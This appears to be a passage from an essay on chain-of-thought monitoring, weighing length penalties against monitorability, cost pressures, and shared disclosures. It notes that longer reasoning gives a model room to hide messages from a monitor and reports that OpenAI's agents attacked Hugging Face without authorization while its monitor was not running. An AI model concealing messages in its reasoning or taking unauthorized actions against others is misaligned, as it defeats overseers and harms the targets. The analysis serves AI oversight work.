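Rambling can also be informative when the model no longer needs it. Suppose a model has learned to decide loan applications without reasoning about them but still writes about each applicant. A length penalty would probably train it to write nothing, and the monitor would lose an unreliable but possibly useful clue about what the model used to consider. On the other hand, longer text gives a model more words in which to hide a message.

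The main argument for some pressure to shorten reasoning is that longer reasoning costs more. A company that bears this cost alone may lose business to competitors. Davies and Bearman think shared disclosures would help by assuring each company that the others are also paying to preserve monitorability.

The extra text helps oversight only if something reads it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without authorization. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the attack, but the monitor wasn't running.

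For ordinary tasks, a generous limit on reasoning length seems a reasonable compromise, because it cuts off loops but leaves room to write the needed steps in plain language. When an agent could do serious harm, longer reasoning is probably worth the extra compute, as long as a monitor reads it before the agent acts.
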